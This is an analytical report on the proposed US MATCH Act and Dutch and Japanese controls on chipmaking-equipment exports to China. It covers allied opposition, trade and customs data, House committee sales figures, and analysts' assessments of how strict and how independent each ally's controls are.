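By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed on a mixture of the two texts, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

| | Original bill | Baumgartner's substitute | Version reported in December |
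|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Unclear |
| Licences for new machines | Refusal | Presumption of denial | Unclear |
| Servicing of restricted machines | Refusal | Licence required | American permission required |

The last row lists a real concession to ASML and Tokyo Electron, since American officials could allow some maintenance to continue, but it does not help the Dutch and Japanese governments keep the decision for themselves.

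The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that its supporters had moved to attach it, with two bills on AI chips, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the move on 3 December, and Faisal described his approval as the last one needed. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, expected a final vote before the holiday recess. If the president signs the bill in late December, the 150 days will run out in the second half of May 2027.

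### Dutch opposition

Dutch ministers have openly opposed the bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, went to Washington in June 2026, the second visit by cabinet members in a short period. He told the Dutch news agency ANP that export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction". He also said the matter concerned Dutch earning capacity and was "for us to decide".

NL Times noted that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had just accused ASML of getting around the restrictions, saying that one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it. That same month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). The Dutch government was evidently willing to work with Washington on chips while it opposed this bill.

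Dutch objections hardened as the vote approached. In mid-November the foreign ministry told Politico that measures reaching beyond a country's borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". The minister warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

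Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" the next day and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). On 2 December, beside French President Emmanuel Macron, Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers the same day, and by 4 December Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress.

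Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Politico reporting cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own interest in the outcome because two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

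The first objection in these statements is that Washington has no right to impose the rules, which is a claim to independence. The second is that the rules go too far, which is an argument for a less strict policy toward China. A government could hold the first view and still adopt most of the bill's restrictions on its own. Sjoerdsma's remarks in November make that seem unlikely, at least for a ban that would end most of ASML's Chinese business.

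### Japan's silence and China's measures

The Japanese companies also have much to lose. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's main targets, and the restrictions on servicing would affect Tokyo Electron. Yet the Japanese government appears to have made no public statements on the bill, in Japanese or English, comparable to those of the Dutch government.

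Japan may be staying quiet because it is lobbying privately, or because it is letting the Europeans face the consequences of a public quarrel with Washington. It may also mind the bill less, since its companies compete directly with American ones and have long expected pressure to accept the same restrictions. Its silence does not show that it agrees with the bill or would comply within 150 days.

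Japan was also in a serious dispute with China. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. On 29 June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the purpose was to curb Japan's "re-militarization" and nuclear ambitions.

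In September China also required cash deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to form thin films on wafers. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, reported that China justified the deposits as a provisional anti-dumping measure and that Japan protested. Neither the deposits nor China's earlier measure is known to be a response to Japan's equipment controls, although Chinese officials had threatened retaliation in 2024. China gave other reasons for both measures, and both followed the Taiwan remarks.

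China has directed its comments on the MATCH Act mainly at Washington. Its commerce ministry warned in April that the act would "severely disrupt" global semiconductor supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. The Dutch also voiced their objections in Beijing, where the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

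## What was sold to China, and how analysts judge the two allies

Sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment to China rose sharply after both governments announced their controls in March 2023. Customs returns, company accounts and data that five toolmakers gave to the US Congress all show the increase. Most of these records combine machines that needed an export licence with machines that did not, so they show the size of the trade better than the effect of the rules.

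### Customs data

China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The Financial Times calculated these figures from Chinese customs data and found that most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Nearly all of these purchases came before either country's controls took effect. Allen and Goldston, who cite the figures in their CSIS paper, blame the months between the announcements and the start of the controls, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile.

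Part of the increase was probably a recovery from a weak 2022. China's equipment imports fell 15% that year, to $34.7 billion, according to the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, and Dutch exports to China in the last quarter were 44% lower than a year earlier.

Japan's equipment exports to China kept growing after its rule took effect. In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi compared Japan's monthly equipment exports to China from January 2021 to December 2023 with its exports to the 42 countries that qualify for bulk licences. They also tracked 27 kinds of machinery that the rule did not cover, to allow for general shifts in trade with each country. After July 2023, exports to China rose by about 75% relative to exports to the other countries, which suggests that the rule did not reduce the trade as a whole.

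The increase in exports to China does not show that the rule increased sales. Japanese customs officers record 22 of the 23 controlled types under a single code that also covers many uncontrolled machines. Exports to the comparison countries were also falling, mainly because Taiwan was buying less, which makes the increase in exports to China look larger.

Chinese import records are more detailed, with ten codes for the same equipment. They show that imports from Japan of one kind of deposition tool fell by about 65% after the rule took effect, while imports of one class of lithography machine rose to about five times their earlier level. The three economists suggest that the lithography tools were older machines that the rule did not cover, and that Chinese plants may have wanted them to make power chips for electric cars. They conclude that the direct effect on trade was "quantitatively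 limited".

By the same method, Chinese imports of one class of Dutch lithography machine rose to about six times their earlier level after 1 September 2023. Hayakawa and colleagues attribute the rise to the licences that let ASML keep shipping until the end of 2023.

*The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa 2024), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, compares how American rules affected the two countries' exports. Hayakawa found that two measures, the addition of SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 and the controls of October 2022, significantly reduced Dutch equipment exports to China, while Japanese exports did not change significantly. American policy may therefore have affected Dutch trade more than Japanese trade before either ally had its own rule. The evidence is weak, however, because the Dutch decline after October 2022 disappears in the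 later paper once the calculation allows for existing trends.

### Sales to companies on American lists

The House Select Committee on the CCP published more detailed figures in October 2025. The five leading toolmakers gave the committee their revenue data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and it assumed the data were accurate. Together, the companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their worldwide revenue.

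The committee separated out sales to "restricted entities", which are Chinese companies on at least one of three US government lists, together with their known affiliates. The lists are the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The table counts only sales to companies that were already on a list when they bought the equipment.

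| Seller | Sales to restricted entities, fiscal 2024 | Share of the seller's China revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | $2.98 billion | About 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | 21.3% |
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together | $0.79 billion | About 4% |

The House Select Committee on the CCP published the percentage only for Tokyo Electron, and the other two are calculated here from its data. ASML's annual report for 2024 gives total net sales of €28.3 billion, of which China accounted for 36%, or about €10.2 billion. That is $11.6 billion at the committee's exchange rate of $1.14 per euro, and $2.98 billion is about 26% of it. Tokyo Electron's percentage implies Chinese revenue of about $5.8 billion. Subtracting both companies' Chinese revenue from the $38 billion total leaves about $20.6 billion for the three American firms.

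ASML sold more than twice as much to these companies as Tokyo Electron did, mainly because it had twice as much business in China. The gap between 26% and 21% is too small to show that one ally was stricter. The two figures also cover different periods, since Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 ended in March 2024 and ASML's in December. Tokyo Electron's share had been 24.6% the year before.

The difference between the allied and American companies is much larger. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to restricted entities more than tripled, while those of the three American firms fell by 56%. The committee concluded that American controls had left the foreign companies free to make sales that their American competitors could not.

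That conclusion depends partly on when Washington listed each buyer. It did not list SwaySure and Pengxinxu, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, until December 2024, so most sales to them do not count as sales to restricted entities. If every company listed by February 2025 is counted, restricted entities provided 19% of worldwide revenue in 2024 for ASML and Tokyo Electron, and 20% for Lam and KLA. American companies had obeyed the lists while selling heavily to Chinese plants that were not yet on them.

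"Restricted" is also an American label. Dutch and Japanese law did not generally forbid these sales, and the committee said it had not looked for violations and was not alleging any. Early data for 2025 showed ASML and Tokyo Electron selling somewhat less to restricted entities than in 2024, but still more than in 2022.

### Which scanners China bought

For ASML, the committee also obtained the number of machines sold. The table gives the percentage of ASML's machines that went to China.

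| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue was much lower, at 36% in 2024, because EUV machines are the most expensive and none went there.

Orders by model are the best available evidence of the Dutch rule's effect. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which the Netherlands had restricted in 2023, fell to zero in 2024. Orders for the NXT:1980i, which the Dutch list did not yet cover, nearly tripled. The rule stopped sales of the restricted machines, and Chinese plants bought the next best model instead.

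This substitution mattered because SMIC can use the NXT:1980i to make 7-nanometre chips, although less efficiently than with newer machines. The buyers said they wanted the scanners for plants making older chips. American licensing covered only certain advanced plants, so a chipmaker could order the same scanner for another site. This remained possible for a year, until the Dutch added the model to their control list.

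There are no comparable figures for Nikon after Japan's rule took effect. In 2022, about one in five of its immersion machines went to China, according to DIGITIMES. Nikon needed a licence for scanners in the class of ASML's NXT:1980i during the year when ASML did not, but it is not publicly known whether METI granted any.

### Why sales rose, and where they stood by 2026

Demand explains much of the increase. Some toolmakers told the House Select Committee on the CCP that they filled Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022 because customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023. China's share of sales rose both because China was buying more and because other countries were buying less.

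Stockpiling also added to sales to China. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, 2024) found that revenue from China had grown faster than revenue from the rest of the world at ASML, the leading Japanese toolmakers and the three big American ones. Since these companies were subject to different rules, lax Dutch or Japanese policy cannot fully explain the growth. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers most likely bought early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought.

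China's share of ASML's revenue then fell. It was 24% in the first quarter of 2025 and about a fifth of annual revenue by November 2026, according to Reiners (2026) in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also declined. The company's finance director, Hiroshi Kawamoto, told Nikkei in late 2025 that equipment for advanced chips would rise to nearly 40% of sales by fiscal 2026, enough to make up for the fall in China (reported in TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown*, 2025). The controls probably contributed to both declines, but so did the end of the stockpiling and the growth of sales elsewhere, which automatically lowers China's share.

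In 2021 China took 39% of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment and 12.5% of Dutch exports, according to DIGITIMES. Japan therefore had more trade at risk, relative to the size of its industry, when it agreed to impose controls. By 2024 ASML depended on China far more than the 2021 figures would suggest.

### Judgments on strictness toward China

Few analysts have ranked the Netherlands and Japan against each other. Most compare both with the United States, and most judge an ally's controls weak or strong by how strict they are toward China.

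Allen and Goldston consider both sets of controls weaker than the American ones. They rely on Kevin Wolf's three gaps and add that an ally's licence requirement, unlike the American one, is not always a ban in practice, giving Japan as an example. They also expect Chinese companies to get around rules that apply only to listed goods by buying through intermediaries or from subsidiaries abroad. Leonard and colleagues also called the Dutch and Japanese measures "less restrictive" than the American ones.

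The main weakness of this judgment is that it rests on published rules. If the House Select Committee on the CCP is right that both governments limit some sales by end user, their practice is stricter than those rules. Both governments already had the power to control equipment on their own, and Allen and Goldston do not claim that the law forced either to be lenient. Their paper leaves open whether the governments were slow to use that power because they were reluctant or because American diplomacy was poor.

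The House committee comes closest to treating the two allies differently. It wrote that the Netherlands and ASML had done "a great service to their allies' security" by keeping EUV machines from China. It was more critical about immersion machines, saying that the American and Dutch governments had restricted them "in halting steps". The committee also objected to ASML's efforts to maintain equipment at plants linked to Huawei.

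Refusing to let China buy EUV machines was probably the most important thing either ally did, because China had no other supplier. The refusal is more limited evidence about the 2023 rules, which came years later, or about Dutch independence. Allen cites a Reuters report that American officials had persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC.

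Tokyo Electron was "a particular concern" to the committee because it competes directly with American toolmakers, whereas ASML has no American rival in lithography. This concern is about who gains when an American company loses an order, and it does not show that Japan's controls are laxer than the Dutch ones. According to the committee's own figures, ASML sold more to restricted entities than Tokyo Electron did, both in dollars and as a share of revenue from China.

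The US licensing record also weakens the committee's case against the allies. Two toolmakers applied for 262 US licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 149. The committee says the approved equipment was very likely not for advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese officials could defend many of the sales it criticised in the same way.

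### Whether Japan's rule had "bite"

In 2023 several observers thought Japan's rule was unusually strict. An anonymous Chinese chip executive called it "more disturbing to China than Washington's sanctions last year". The quotation comes from a news article reposted on a defence forum under the title *Japan is about to murder its IC equipment industry*. The article pointed out that the rule could cover equipment for chips as old as the 45-nanometre generation. This fear had some basis, because immersion scanners can make both old and new chips. But most other entries on Japan's list cover tools that only recent chips require.

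TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports* reported that Japanese officials also said their restrictions went further than the American ones, because exporters needed licences for every region. This made the rule broader but no stricter toward China.

Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China, some in Tokyo feel uneasy* reported in July 2023 that the Biden administration was expected to update its own controls, partly to match Japan's broader list of tools. It also reported that the administration might go further than the Netherlands in limiting what ASML could supply to certain Chinese plants. American officials thus appear to have wanted to adopt parts of Japan's list and make up for gaps in the Dutch one. This comparison applies only to the summer of 2023, before the Dutch extended their list to older scanners and other kinds of equipment.

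*Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors: A Plurilateral Approach with Bite*, an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal, gives two main reasons for saying the Japanese rule has "bite". The rule has direct legal and possibly financial consequences for Japan's leading toolmakers, and it departs from Japan's habit of controlling only items on multilateral lists. Both are reasons to take the rule seriously as law, but the article calls its effectiveness "as yet uncertain" and does not rank it against the Dutch rule.

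Asia Times' *Japan enacts chip export controls at US behest* (2023) was more sceptical. It described the wording as deliberately vague, allowing the government to support Washington while keeping discretion over licences, and said the controls "might be quite limited" in practice. The list entries are mostly precise, so the criticism of vagueness applies better to the licensing policy than to the list. The trade data support the prediction of limited effects, at least until the end of 2023.

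### The EU's claim of "no leakage"

EU trade commissioner Šefčovič defended European controls on 30 November 2026 as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He was responding to the MATCH Act, and argued for European independence on the grounds that Washington has no reason to impose its own controls if Europe's already work.

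The claim is hard to test. If leakage means controlled machines reaching China without a licence, the main allegation against the Dutch is Howard Lutnick's, which ASML denies. The committee's investigation did not examine compliance, so it cannot settle the matter. Most American criticism, however, concerns sales and repairs that Dutch law permits. The MATCH Act is meant to stop these, and they could continue even if European controls had no leaks.

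### Judgments on independence from Washington

Reiners doubts that Europe and the United States have the same aims, calling European policy toward China "fundamentally defensive" and saying that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector. If so, Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act reflects different aims as well as concern for ASML's revenue. Reiners warns that forcing Europe to copy American policy could strengthen anti-American politicians there, but also wants EU countries to keep their promises to depend less on China.

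On Japan, Hayakawa and colleagues similarly argue that "middle powers" should examine how far to cooperate with the United States on restricting particular technologies, and whether doing so is worthwhile if their most competitive companies bear the cost. They also want governments to disclose more about how the controls work, since neither American nor Japanese authorities publish details of how much trade the controls stop.
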